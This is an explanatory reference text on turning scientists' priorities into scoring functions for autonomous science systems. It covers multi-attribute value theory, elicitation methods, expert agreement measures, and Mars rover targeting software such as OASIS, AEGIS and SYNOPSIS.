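# Turning Scientists' Value Judgments into Objectives for Autonomous Systems

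## From a scientist's judgment to a scoring function

Autonomous systems in science are machines and programs that select what to observe, make or study without asking a scientist each time. They include planetary rovers, telescope schedulers, software that designs molecules and, more recently, AI research agents. Every selection depends on a judgment about what is scientifically worthwhile. The people who hold that judgment are usually absent when the system acts, so engineers have to express it beforehand as a scoring function. This is a formula or trained model that gives each option a number so that the system can pick the option with the highest. A scoring function differs from a scoring rule, which grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If a scoring rule is proper, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

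*Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains that after NASA's Curiosity rover drives, images of its new surroundings reach Earth only shortly before the team begins to plan the next day. The team can't target rocks it hasn't seen, so the hours after a drive used to go to observations that need no aiming, such as panoramas and pictures of the sky. Since 2016, a program called AEGIS has used those hours to select targets on its own. It outlines rocks in a camera image, measures properties such as brightness, shape and distance, and discards rocks that are too small or too far away. It then ranks the rest by how closely they match ideal values that the science team chose in advance, and points a laser instrument at the top-ranked rock.

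Not all autonomy needs such a ranking. Since October 2023, the newer rover Perseverance has run on planning software that adjusts its activities to Martian conditions and to the time tasks actually take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Better scheduling reduces idle time, but for a rover to choose which rock to study in the time saved, somebody has to find out what geologists want and turn it into numbers. Elicitation is the structured procedure for getting usable judgments from experts. Most of its theory comes from decision analysis, the branch of operations research concerned with choices that involve several objectives at once.

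### The weighted sum and what it assumes

The commonest scoring function in decision analysis is a weighted sum. Let x be a rock, and let x₁ to xₙ be its attributes, meaning measurable properties such as brightness or coarseness of texture. Then

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Each vᵢ converts a raw measurement into a value between 0, for the worst level of the attribute, and 1, for the best. The weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, set how much each attribute counts. Each vᵢ can be a straight line or a curve. If extra brightness stops mattering beyond some point, the curve flattens there. If scientists prefer a medium grain size, the curve peaks in the middle, which is one way to express AEGIS's "similarity to an ideal" in this form. Purists exclude peaked curves from the definition of a value function, but *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*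 (2024), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, allows them on the grounds that they don't harm the analysis.

A weighted sum will not fit every expert. With three or more attributes, one exists that reproduces an expert's preferences if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) sets out this condition formally. Suppose a geologist would give up two points of brightness for one point of texture when the rock is close to the rover. A weighted sum fits only if the geologist would accept the same exchange when the rock is far away. If brightness matters more with distance, perhaps because dim rocks give poor readings from afar, no choice of weights and curves will reproduce the geologist's choices.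 In an interview, the warning sign is an expert who says "it depends" instead of answering, and the Government Analysis Function advises analysts not to ignore this. They can often fix the problem by redefining the attributes, for instance by replacing brightness and distance with expected signal strength.

With only two attributes, there is no third to hold fixed, so the requirement is instead the corresponding trade-offs condition. Roughly, the rate at which the expert trades one attribute for the other must be the product of a factor that depends only on the first and a factor that depends only on the second.

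Independence guarantees that a suitable weighted sum exists, but an analyst can still fail to find it. The usual way to draw a curve vᵢ is to ask what level of the attribute would give half the improvement of going from worst to best. This question makes sense on its own only if an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others, a further condition called difference independence. In an example from Smith and Dyer, a person values a life as its quality of health, times the square root of its length in years, times a term for consumption. These preferences pass the independence test, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but they fail difference independence because better health is worth more to this person in a longer life. Asked for the midpoint of health between 0.2 and 1, the person naturally answers 0.6, but the weighted sum that ranks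 lives correctly needs 0.447. An analyst who uses such answers directly ends up adding things the person multiplies, and may rank the options wrongly. The same could happen with rocks, where fine layering might matter more on a rock large enough for several laser shots.

Their paper is written as an argument between the two of them, and Smith concedes at the end that he had not appreciated this condition before. Some economists reject asking "how much better" because no choice a person could make would reveal the answer. Dyer replies that people answer such questions willingly. Both positions matter for elicitation because some procedures depend on judgments of "how much better" and others need only choices.

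### Five ways to elicit it

The most obvious way to get weights is to ask experts for them directly. Ivanco and Jones, in *Assessing the Science Benefit of Space Mission Concepts in the Formulation Phase*, describe how NASA did this for a set of proposed Earth-observing missions. Ten experts scored the importance of each physical quantity the missions might measure, from 1 (the science objective survives without it) to 5 (the objective cannot be achieved without it). The facilitators plotted the spread of scores and brought the experts together. Those with outlying scores explained their reasoning, and the experts revised their scores during the meeting until they found the remaining disagreement acceptable. The facilitators then rescaled the scores to sum to 1, multiplied each by a number for how well a given mission would measure that quantity, and added the products. This method takes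 little of the experts' time and is easy to explain. Its weakness is the question it asks the experts to answer. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, object that "how important is this attribute?" has no mathematical definition until someone says how far the attribute can vary.

Swing weighting takes the range of each attribute into account. The analyst describes an imaginary rock with every attribute at its worst level and asks which single attribute the expert would most like to move to its best. That swing gets 100 points. The expert rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights. With two attributes, if going from the worst texture to the best earns 100 and going from the dullest rock to the brightest earns 67, the weights are about 0.6 and 0.4. The expert has to keep both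 ends of every scale in mind, which is more work and easy to get wrong. Parnell and Trainor report that their students say they understand swing weights but go back to plain importance as soon as they meet an attribute they feel they know.

Ranking takes less effort. The expert puts the swings in order without giving any numbers, and a formula converts the order into weights. A common choice is the rank order centroid, which averages all the sets of weights compatible with the order. For three attributes, the weights are always 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, whoever the expert is. This is crude, but the Government Analysis Function notes that people tend to give the same order when asked again, whereas numerical ratings of strength of preference are much less repeatable. Experts can also rank the options themselves, such as twenty photographs of rocks, and the analyst then finds weights that reproduce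 the order.

In a pairwise comparison the expert sees two options and says which is better. Nothing else is required, not even a view about which attributes matter. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option i a score sᵢ and sets the probability that the expert prefers i to j at

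P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

In the model, the probability that an expert chooses one rock over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scoring rock has a 73% chance of being chosen if the difference is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the analyst also assumes that each score is a weighted sum of attributes, the fit yields the weights, and the function can then score rocks that no expert has compared.

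Under the model, odds multiply along a chain, which can be checked against an expert's answers. An expert who prefers A to B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B to C two times out of three (2 to 1) should prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The model fails for experts who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no single number per option can represent those preferences. Asking about every pair also takes many questions, 190 for twenty rocks. The redundant answers help expose inconsistency, but in practice analysts usually ask about only a sample of the pairs.

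Inferring weights from past choices doesn't require asking the expert new questions. The analyst takes an archive of decisions, such as which rocks a team targeted and which it passed over, and finds the weights that best explain them, often with the same formula as above. The data take little effort to collect and record real decisions. But archives often omit the options nobody chose, which leaves the analyst with nothing to compare the chosen ones against. Decisions also depend on circumstances at the time. If a team skipped a fascinating outcrop because the battery was low, the fitted weights will reflect that constraint as if it were a scientific preference. And if coarse rocks in the archive were nearly always bright, no statistical method can determine which property the team wanted.

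### Weights and the range of the scale

Weights apply only to the scales they were chosen for, whichever procedure produces them. For example, suppose texture and brightness are each scored from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.6 for texture and 0.4 for brightness. Rock P has texture 8 and brightness 2, and Rock Q has texture 5 and brightness 9.

V(P) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56
V(Q) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

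Q wins. If the analyst then rescales texture to the range in view, with 5 as the bottom of the scale and 8 as the top, P's texture value rises to 1 and Q's falls to 0.

V(P) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68
V(Q) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

P wins comfortably, even though the rocks and weights have not changed. The texture weight of 0.6 used to be spread over a range of ten points and is now spread over three, so each point of texture counts more than three times as much. The remedy is to shrink the weight in proportion to the range. Texture then gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 against 0.4 for brightness, or 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling to a total of 1. With these weights, Q is ahead again, by 0.62 to 0.45.

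An expert who understood the rescaling would make this correction unprompted, but psychologists have found that people mostly adjust too little. Monat (2009) collected the experiments in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. Several report an index that is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they ignore the range. In a 1976 experiment by Levin, Kim and Corry, students judged other students from midterm and final grades, and the spread of the grades did not affect the weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found negligible adjustment.

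How much people adjust their weights to attribute ranges depends a good deal on the elicitation procedure. Fischer compared three procedures in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Direct importance weights scored only 0.12 on the index, swing weights 0.62, and weights derived from explicit trade-offs between attributes 0.63 to 0.78. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber also found too little adjustment, but the shortfall was smaller when they inferred the weights by regression than when people stated them as ratios.

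Familiarity may explain part of this. Beattie and Baron saw no adjustment for the range in five of their six experiments. Respondents did adjust in the sixth, which used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that they could not connect to anything they knew. Several of these experiments used students, so extending the result to working scientists is a guess, but an experienced geologist has a firm personal sense of what "coarse" means and might be especially slow to set it aside.

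The range of options can affect actual choices too. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of products in a laboratory. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, and the estimates implied that the average participant would pay about 17% more once a seemingly irrelevant option was added. A given price difference apparently mattered less when the range was wider. This complicates elicitation, because weights inferred from pairwise comparisons or from an archive will depend to some extent on which other options the experts saw.

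Partly correcting the weights can still leave the wrong option ranked first. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses among three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100. When this trivial price difference is stretched to fill the scale, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins despite being worst or joint worst on everything else. With weights adjusted to an index of 0.62, the level of Fischer's swing weighting, the Cavalier still beats the much better Accord, by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat proposes setting the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels in the decision-maker's experience, rather than those among the options at hand, and then using plain importance weights.

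The proposal's fixed scales suit autonomous systems well. A rover meets different rocks at every stop, so software that rescaled each attribute to the rocks in view would silently change the meaning of its weights each time the rover moved. The NASA mission panel avoided a similar problem by tying its quality scale to required minimum performance, so that a new mission concept could enter the comparison without affecting the weights. The proposal's use of importance weights is doubtful. They work on fixed scales only if experts have roughly those scales in mind when they answer, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others. If the analyst asks about swings between the fixed ends of a scale, swing weights match that scale and do not count the range twice, contrary to Monat's objection.

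### Agreement, and three tests of a scoring function

So far there has been a single expert, but scientists disagree. The raw measure of agreement between experts is the share of cases in which they make the same choice, and it flatters them, because two people who flip coins over pairs of rocks will match half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

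If two geologists agree on 70% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters most when one answer dominates. Two experts who each dismiss 90% of rocks as uninteresting would agree 82% of the time even if each chose those rocks at random, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

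Disagreement also limits how many of the scientists' votes any scoring function can match, since a function gives only one answer per pair. This limit is the agreement ceiling. If ten geologists split 10–0, 7–3 and 5–5 on three pairs of rocks, a function that always picks the majority's choice matches 100%, 70% and 50% of the votes, or 73% on average, and no function can match more.

A scoring function can match experts' judgments more often than the experts match each other's. In the example above, two geologists picked at random agree on about 66% of votes, but the majority function matches 73%. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, describe a widespread assumption in language processing that a machine cannot do better than the rate at which human annotators agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator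 agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a large set of simulations to show that a model can agree with an annotator more than a second annotator does, especially when the annotators are noisy. This happens because a good model makes fewer mistakes than the second annotator. There is still an upper limit, but it is higher than the rate of agreement between pairs of experts. With further assumptions, one can compute a numerical bound from kappa, as researchers have done for chemists choosing between molecules.

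Claims that a scoring function "matches the experts" can refer to different tests. The narrowest compares the function with the same expert's repeated choices. A geologist who sees the same pairs again a month later will change some answers. The share that stay the same is the geologist's self-consistency, and it indicates how much of a mismatch comes from the expert's inconsistency rather than a fault in the function. Few researchers measure it. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed work on language data, where agreement between annotators is routinely reported, and found few reports of self-consistency. Its own experiments found that annotators answered inconsistently on four different tasks.

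Researchers can also test a scoring function against the judgments of experts who had no part in building it. A function fitted closely to a single geologist may reproduce that person's choices very well and still do badly on this test, because it has learned personal taste along with shared judgment. Whether that counts as failure depends on whose priorities the system is meant to serve.

Neither comparison establishes that the choices were good. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that two annotators can give the same label and both be wrong. Scientific priorities seldom have known correct answers to check against. The nearest substitute is later judgment, meaning what experts conclude after they have seen the selected option, its results or new data. Suppose the rover follows its weights to rock Q, and the laser finds the same dusty basalt as at the last ten stops.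 The function predicted the geologists' choice correctly, but they now wish it had picked P. On Curiosity, the evidence for this later judgment sometimes arrives within a day. Francis and Estlin describe cases where measurements of a rock selected by AEGIS reached Earth before the next planning session, and the team decided that the chemistry was worth a second look.

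## Ranking images and choosing rocks on Mars

AEGIS grew out of OASIS, the Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System, which a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed for a different problem. By the early 2000s, planetary rovers could drive far enough to take more pictures than their radio links could carry back to Earth, so scientists would never see much of what a rover drove past. The team wanted a rover to take pictures freely during a drive, rank them by scientific value, and send the highest-ranked first until the available transmission time ran out.

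### Three ways to rank a rock

OASIS ranks each image by the most important rock in it. *Techniques for Onboard Prioritization of Science Data for Transmission* (Castaño, Anderson and colleagues, 2003) describes the method. From a stereo pair of photographs, the software works out how high each point lies above the ground and outlines whatever sticks up. It then measures each rock's brightness, texture and shape. For texture, it applies 12 filters, each of which responds to variation in brightness at one scale and in one direction. For shape, it fits an ellipse to the outline and records how elongated the ellipse is, how poorly it fits and how angular the outline is. Geologists care about shape because it hints at a rock's history. A well-rounded rock may have travelled a long way in water, while a jagged one probably lies close to its source.

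One way to rank the rocks is by their distance from a target signature. The scientist specifies a desired value tᵢ for each attribute that matters, and a weight wᵢ for its importance. The software computes

d(x) = √( Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)² )

and puts the rock with the smallest distance first. Squaring the distance does not change the order, so this is a weighted sum with peaked curves, and it depends on the same independence condition.

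In JPL's demonstration, a scientist asked for round rocks, meaning ones with low elongation and a close fit to an ellipse. Suppose rock A scores 0.3 for elongation and 0.2 for misfit, and rock B scores 0.1 and 0.4. With equal weights of 1, A is closer to the ideal, at a distance of 0.36 against B's 0.41. The scientist could also reasonably define "round" by tripling the weight on elongation, which would put B first, at 0.44 against A's 0.56.

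Geologists could set a signature by typing the desired values and weights into a graphical interface, or by picking a rock from the images and asking for others like it. If they picked a rock, they did not have to express roundness as a number. They did have to specify which properties the other rocks should share with the example, because a dark, smooth, round rock might be interesting for any of those three properties.

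Matching rocks to a signature finds only what someone has specified in advance, so the team added novelty detection to find surprises. It gives a high rank to rocks unlike the others and has three versions. The simplest sorts the rocks into clusters and scores each rock by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Another fits a probability distribution to rocks seen earlier and gives the highest scores to the least likely rocks under that distribution. The last draws a boundary around all previous rocks in the space of attributes and scores a new rock by how far it falls outside the boundary. None of the three needs a scientist to state a preference, but the choice of attributes limits the kinds of novelty the software can detect.

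The remaining method, representative sampling, is meant to find ordinary rocks. If a rover sends back images at random, the most common kind of rock will dominate and rarer kinds may never appear. OASIS therefore groups the rocks into classes and gives priority to the most typical member of each. Scientists do set weights for this method, because the grouping depends on what they want to tell apart. Brightness and texture usually separate rock types, but a geologist looking for signs of an ancient flood may care more about size, because floods can sort rocks by size across a surface.

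Novelty detection favours rocks far from the cluster centres, while representative sampling favours rocks close to them. *Current Results from a Rover Science Data Analysis System* (Castano, Judd and colleagues, 2005) describes a further algorithm that merged the three rankings into a single list of images for transmission. Dividing that list between typical and strange rocks also requires a judgment of scientific value, which the weights on brightness and texture do not supply.

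### The petrified wood

The best-known result from OASIS came from a field test near Flagstaff, Arizona, in August 2002. Geologists working remotely studied the surroundings of an experimental rover, FIDO, through its instruments, and failed to identify a piece of petrified wood in its images. Scientists on the OASIS team who had both studied the images and visited the site later called it one of the most important rocks in the set. When Castaño and colleagues ran the boundary-based novelty method on 178 rocks from 25 images, the image with the petrified wood ranked sixth.

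This is a rare case in which a scoring function can be compared with a later judgment, and the software did better than the people, but it is weak evidence for the method. The team pointed out that a random ordering would put the image in the top six 24% of the time. The image would have reached Earth only if the rover had room for at least six images. The petrified wood is also a single example, chosen because it was striking. The scientists who recognised its importance had been to the site, so they may have known things that no ranking could recover from the photographs. Castaño and colleagues called the result promising and expected to need scientists' help in tuning the method, because a statistically unusual rock can be of little scientific interest.

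OASIS could also act on what it found. In tests with FIDO at JPL, a high-ranking rock triggered a "science alert", and planning software then tried to fit in an extra observation. Castano, Estlin and colleagues explain in *OASIS* that the planner treated an ordinary request of this kind as optional. The extra observation could use spare time and power, but it could not displace one that the team on Earth had ordered. A badly chosen signature could therefore waste only resources that the scientists had not already claimed. In one representative run, the software processed 11 images, found 103 rocks and raised five alerts. The run showed that the system worked from end to end, but not that a geologist would have stopped for the same five rocks.

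The tests of OASIS's cloud detector relied more on scientists' judgments. A scientist labelled 210 images from the rover Opportunity by hand, and the software matched the labels more than 93% of the time. It raised eleven false alarms and missed three clouds, all of which the scientist had marked as merely possible. JPL later uploaded this detector, along with one for dust devils, to its rovers on Mars. But detecting a cloud in an image is much easier than judging which of two rocks is more worth studying.

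### How far geologists agree on a ranking

Castaño and colleagues expected scientists to be extremely reluctant to let software decide which data to send to Earth, so they planned to test its rankings against those of experts. They built a website where planetary geologists anywhere in the world could rank sets of images by priority and add notes explaining their decisions. The team would then use standard ranking statistics to measure how consistent the experts were with each other and how closely the algorithms matched them.

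In February 2005, JPL published a quantitative technique for evaluating such rankings and applied it to the experts' own rankings. JPL reasoned that agreement among people can provide an upper limit on how closely an algorithm should be expected to agree with them.

This is the agreement ceiling again, but for whole rankings instead of pairs. The textbook measure of agreement between several rankings is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. To compute it, an analyst takes the average rank that each image received and divides the variance of these averages by the variance they would have if everyone had given the same order. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every image ends up with the same average rank. For m experts whose rankings have an average correlation of r with each other,

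W = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

and no fixed ranking can have an average correlation with the experts higher than the square root of W. Suppose ten geologists' rankings correlate at 0.4 on average. W is then 0.46, and the limit is about 0.68. As with pairs, the ceiling is higher than the experts' average agreement with each other.

An algorithm trained to match experts also learns to repeat their mistakes. One trained to match the remote geologists in Arizona would not have learned to pick out the petrified wood.

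### AEGIS on Curiosity and Perseverance

AEGIS brought the target signature into routine use on Mars. JPL first developed the system for Opportunity, where it found interesting rocks in navigation images so that the rover could photograph them again with a sharper camera. On Curiosity, AEGIS aims ChemCam, a laser instrument that vaporises a speck of rock up to seven metres away and identifies the elements in it from the light the plasma gives off.

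In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images*, Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues write that the science team might specify low brightness or a large area in its signature. For each outlined candidate, the software computes nine quantities. Two describe the brightness inside the outline (its average and spread), three describe the outline (area, perimeter and ruggedness), and the other four come from fitting an ellipse. Much more elaborate calculations aren't feasible because Curiosity's processor runs at 133 MHz and AEGIS has only 16 megabytes of memory.

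The rover sends back the signature along with the image and the list of candidates, so the team can see what the software was looking for, what it could have chosen and what it chose. Including the rejected candidates makes this record unusually useful for studying the software's choices.

*Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) reports that AEGIS had selected more than 250 targets on Curiosity by 2020, and that the science team was using ChemCam more as a result. AEGIS usually chooses one or two targets after a drive. Both Curiosity and Perseverance were still using it in 2025, according to *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft* (Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues, 2025).

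Years of use by working scientists are some evidence that the selections are useful, because a team that found them useless could stop asking for them. But continued use is weak evidence of quality, because the alternative in the hours after a drive is no aimed laser measurement at all, and measuring even a mediocre rock is better than that. To find out how good the choices are, researchers have to compare them with other choices from the same images.

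### Would a scientist have picked the same rocks?

Wagstaff, Francis and several colleagues made such a comparison to learn whether a rover could spot novel rocks, a task AEGIS was not designed for. They used AEGIS and random choice as baselines. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection in Planetary Imaging* reports initial experiments on 6,630 candidate targets that AEGIS had considered on Curiosity. A member of the rover's science operations team independently marked the targets a good algorithm should find, such as layered rocks, unusual light-toned textures and small pale veins. In three scenarios, a method called Local RX ranked such targets first most often, followed by a method called DEMUD and by AEGIS.

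The 2020 paper extended the test. From 6,005 candidates that covered at least 100 pixels, co-author Raymond Francis listed 108 that the science team might have considered novel or interesting at the time and that had not appeared in earlier navigation images. The list covered about a year of the mission, including 28 Martian days with at least one novel target. For each of these days, every method picked its top two candidates, and the methods that compare a rock with previous ones could use only data from earlier days. A method's score is the number of its picks on Francis's list, out of a possible 54.

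The methods define novelty differently. PCA and DEMUD build a compressed model of earlier rocks and treat a new rock as novel if the model reconstructs it badly. RX measures a rock's distance from the average earlier rock, and Isolation Forest measures how easily random cuts through the data separate a rock from the rest. Local RX compares each pixel with its immediate surroundings. The researchers also tested the methods with different descriptions of the rocks.

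| Method | Raw pixels | Brightness statistics | Brightness and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 27 | 23 | 34 |
| Local RX | 33 | – | – |
| DEMUD | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| PCA | 32 | 25 | 31 |
| RX | – | 21 | 32 |

AEGIS scored 23 and random choice averaged 14.5, so AEGIS found about 60% more novel targets than chance, even though nobody had set it to look for novelty. The team's requests evidently overlapped with what Francis considered novel. The result does not show how often AEGIS picks the kind of target the team specified in its signature, because the list recorded novelty and not the team's priorities on the day.

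Wagstaff and colleagues emphasise that every novelty method beat AEGIS when given the description of the rocks that worked best for that method. But with brightness statistics alone, Isolation Forest only tied with AEGIS, and RX did worse. The winning score of 34 is the highest of twelve combinations tried on the same 28 days, so it probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. A difference of one or two targets between the leaders means little. The choice of attributes can matter more than the choice of algorithm, since Isolation Forest's score rises from 23 to 34 when it also gets information about shape.

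The other weakness is that the comparison rests on one person's list. Francis knew the mission and AEGIS well, but without a second judge we can't calculate kappa or tell how many of the 108 targets another scientist would have included. An algorithm that scored 34 might have scored noticeably higher or lower against a colleague's list.

The researchers also examined cases where several algorithms chose a rock that was not on the list. On one day, Francis had listed two plate-like exposures of eroded layers. Some methods also chose a third exposure of the same kind, which was farther away and partly covered with sand. It was just as novel, but the laser would probably have hit the sand, and the science team generally prefers to measure rock. The list was supposed to record novelty, but it also reflected this practical criterion. In the terms of this reference, the criterion was revealed and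 not stated, and the researchers found it only because they examined the apparent errors. For the software to apply it, a team would have to add an attribute for sand cover or for the chance of a clean measurement.

Other disagreements came from the first stage, in which software outlines the rocks. On another day, the software had apparently merged several rocks into one candidate, which gave the candidate odd measurements and so a high novelty score. Kerner and colleagues found a worse case when they tested the methods on images from Curiosity's 637th day on Mars, which show two large meteorites. None of the methods chose the meteorites in the grey navigation image, at least partly because the outlining software had not detected them as candidates. Changing the scoring weights cannot fix such an error, because the scoring function only ranks detected candidates. In a colour image taken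 three days later, all the selections were on the meteorites.

Some of what geologists look for, such as layering, is also hard to express in AEGIS's nine measurements. Layering shows how a rock formed, and it was one of the reasons Francis called certain targets novel, but a layered rock and a plain one can have the same size, outline and average brightness. In *Scientist-Guided Autonomy for Self-Reliant Rovers*, Doran, Rebbapragada and colleagues developed a measure of layering. Their program finds the direction in which brightness changes at each point of an image. Parallel layers make these directions cluster around one angle, so the program estimates how much of the image follows a common direction and how much is noise. They tested it on 50 close-up images from Curiosity, half of them with visible layers. In a randomly chosen pair of one layered and one unlayered image, the program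 gave the layered one the higher score about 92% of the time. With such a measure, scientists could include layering directly in a signature instead of relying on brightness and shape to indicate it.

Novelty scores could supplement signatures, which Wagstaff and colleagues do not propose to replace. A rover allowed two targets after a drive could choose the best match to the signature and the most novel rock. These would usually be different rocks, since AEGIS and Isolation Forest shared only 15 of their 56 selections when rocks were described by brightness and shape. If there is time for only one target, the team could set a novelty threshold above which a novel rock replaces the best match. Either way, scientists would have to decide how much an unexpected rock is worth compared with one that matches their signature.

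### Learning a ranking from clicks

Writing a good signature takes time and some knowledge of how the software measures rocks. On past missions, machine-learning engineers worked with scientists to build each valuation model by hand, and the models were hard to change. The ReRank interface is meant to let scientists build these models themselves. It shows them a landscape in two and three dimensions, and they click on the targets that interest them. The software learns a scoring function from the clicks, shows which attributes the function weights most heavily, and uses it to score targets in new scenes. Its developers have in mind missions such as Endurance-A, a proposed long-distance lunar rover, where priorities may change after landing and scientists may have several spacecraft to monitor.

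ReRank's learning method is the ranking support vector machine. In its usual form, it looks for weights w such that for every preferred target i and every less preferred target j,

w · xᵢ ≥ w · xⱼ + 1 − ξᵢⱼ

where w · x is the weighted sum of a target's attributes and ξᵢⱼ is a penalty for pairs that the function gets wrong or separates too narrowly. The method keeps both the weights and the total penalty small. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it depends only on differences between scores, but it does not estimate how likely the scientist is to choose one target over another.

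Clicking is quick, but it is unclear what a missing click means. A scientist who clicks on one rock may have rejected its neighbour, overlooked it or thought that one example was enough. If the software treats every unclicked rock as less preferred, it will learn from rejections that never happened. Clicks also can't separate properties that always occur together. Displaying the learned preferences helps with this, because a scientist who sees an unwanted heavy weight on darkness can click on some pale rocks to correct it. A strong test would be to have geologists train the system on one landscape and then compare its ranking of another with their own. Until ReRank passes such a test, it is a promising way to collect scientists' judgments, but it hasn't been shown to reproduce them.

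### Deciding what to send home

SYNOPSIS, which Wronkiewicz and colleagues presented in 2025, returns to the problem that OASIS started with, namely which data to transmit first. It covers several instruments at once, and it handles the tension between value and variety with an explicit formula. Each observation i gets a utility uᵢ, which estimates its value to the science team, and a list of numbers that describe its content. SYNOPSIS fills the transmission queue one item at a time, and always adds the observation with the highest value of

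uᵢ × (1 − α × sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between observation i and the most similar one that the spacecraft has already sent or queued. The team chooses α, between 0 and 1. At 0, only utility counts. At 1, an exact duplicate of something already in the queue is worth nothing.

Suppose one sample has a utility of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.9 to a sample in the queue, while another has a utility of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.2. The first ranks higher when α is 0, but the second overtakes it once α passes one third and leads by 0.60 to 0.10 when α is 1. Scientists who use SYNOPSIS therefore have to quantify how much less they value a second observation of the same thing, a preference they seldom state.

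Wronkiewicz and colleagues tested the system on real ChemCam measurements from 11 sites that Curiosity had sampled over ten Martian days. They assumed that a relay orbiter had failed or other missions had taken up most of the radio time, and that the rover could work out the chemistry on board, which people on Earth normally do. Utility was the concentration of manganese, because high levels can point to past water and habitable conditions. Eight other oxides described the content. With α at 1, SYNOPSIS ranked a sample with a manganese score of 0.75 third, ahead of two with the maximum score of 1, because its other chemistry was so different.

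SYNOPSIS always accumulated utility faster than sending the data in the order of collection, and it often accumulated variety faster too, though by a smaller and less reliable margin. These results are little evidence of scientific value, because the researchers measured utility with the same manganese score that the software used to sort the data, so a large gain was almost guaranteed. The experiment confirms that the queue follows its settings, but it did not test whether geologists short of radio time would have wanted those samples first. Wronkiewicz and colleagues say that scientists must help to define both the utility and the description for each instrument, but they leave the method to the developers of the individual algorithms.

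SYNOPSIS also has rules for cases where the value of one observation depends on another. ChemCam photographs a rock before and after it fires the laser, and the photographs matter more if the laser found something. A weighted sum cannot express this dependence. In the simulation, each photograph started with a utility of 0.1, and a rule raised this to 0.3 if at least one associated laser measurement scored 0.75 or more for manganese. If none did, the "before" photograph went to the bottom of the queue, because the "after" photograph at least shows where the laser hit. Scientists can easily read and dispute rules with thresholds, and the researchers in the Atacama Desert described in the next section also wrote priorities this way. Someone still has to choose the numbers, and here the developers chose them for the demonstration. On a real mission, scientists could change the rules as they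 learned more about a site, and operators could move any item to the front or back of the queue by hand.

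## Priorities written as rewards and thresholds in the Atacama Desert

In the SYNOPSIS demonstration, the developers chose the thresholds. In 2004, a team at Carnegie Mellon University asked scientists to supply such numbers themselves. The scientists were using a rover called Zoë to look for life in Chile's Atacama Desert, one of the driest places on Earth, under constraints like those of a Mars mission. Zoë could drive for kilometres between commands, far beyond the terrain the scientists had seen.

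In *Concepts for Science Autonomy during Robotic Traverse and Survey*, Smith, Niekum and colleagues (2005) designed a language for stating priorities about such unseen ground. They kept the priorities separate from the software that steers the rover, partly to make the software easier to test. Ideally, two groups of scientists would explore the same site with different software, and the team would compare how accurate their conclusions were. But scientific conclusions are hard to grade, a group can see a site for the first time only once, and scientists are difficult to assemble repeatedly. Once the priorities form an explicit scoring function, engineers can repeat a traverse as often as they like and score the results without the scientists. Such a test measures how well a rover pursues the written priorities, but not whether the scientists wrote down the right ones.

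### A score for the whole data set

The language builds on OASIS's target signatures, but it scores a whole data set instead of a single rock. A sample dᵢ is everything the rover records about one patch of ground, roughly five metres square. For a data set D of n samples,

V(D) = Σᵢ Σₜ match(t, dᵢ) × reward(t) × Q(t, dᵢ) × N(t, dᵢ)

The sum runs over every sample and every target signature t. The match is a number from 0 to 1, and the reward is the number of points for a full match. Q and N are normally 1. The quantity discount Q drops to 0 once the number of earlier samples that match t, divided by n, reaches a cap. This prevents the rover from using its whole allowance on one kind of rock. The neighbour discount N drops to 0 if an earlier sample within a set distance matched t, because a second example from the same spot would be redundant.

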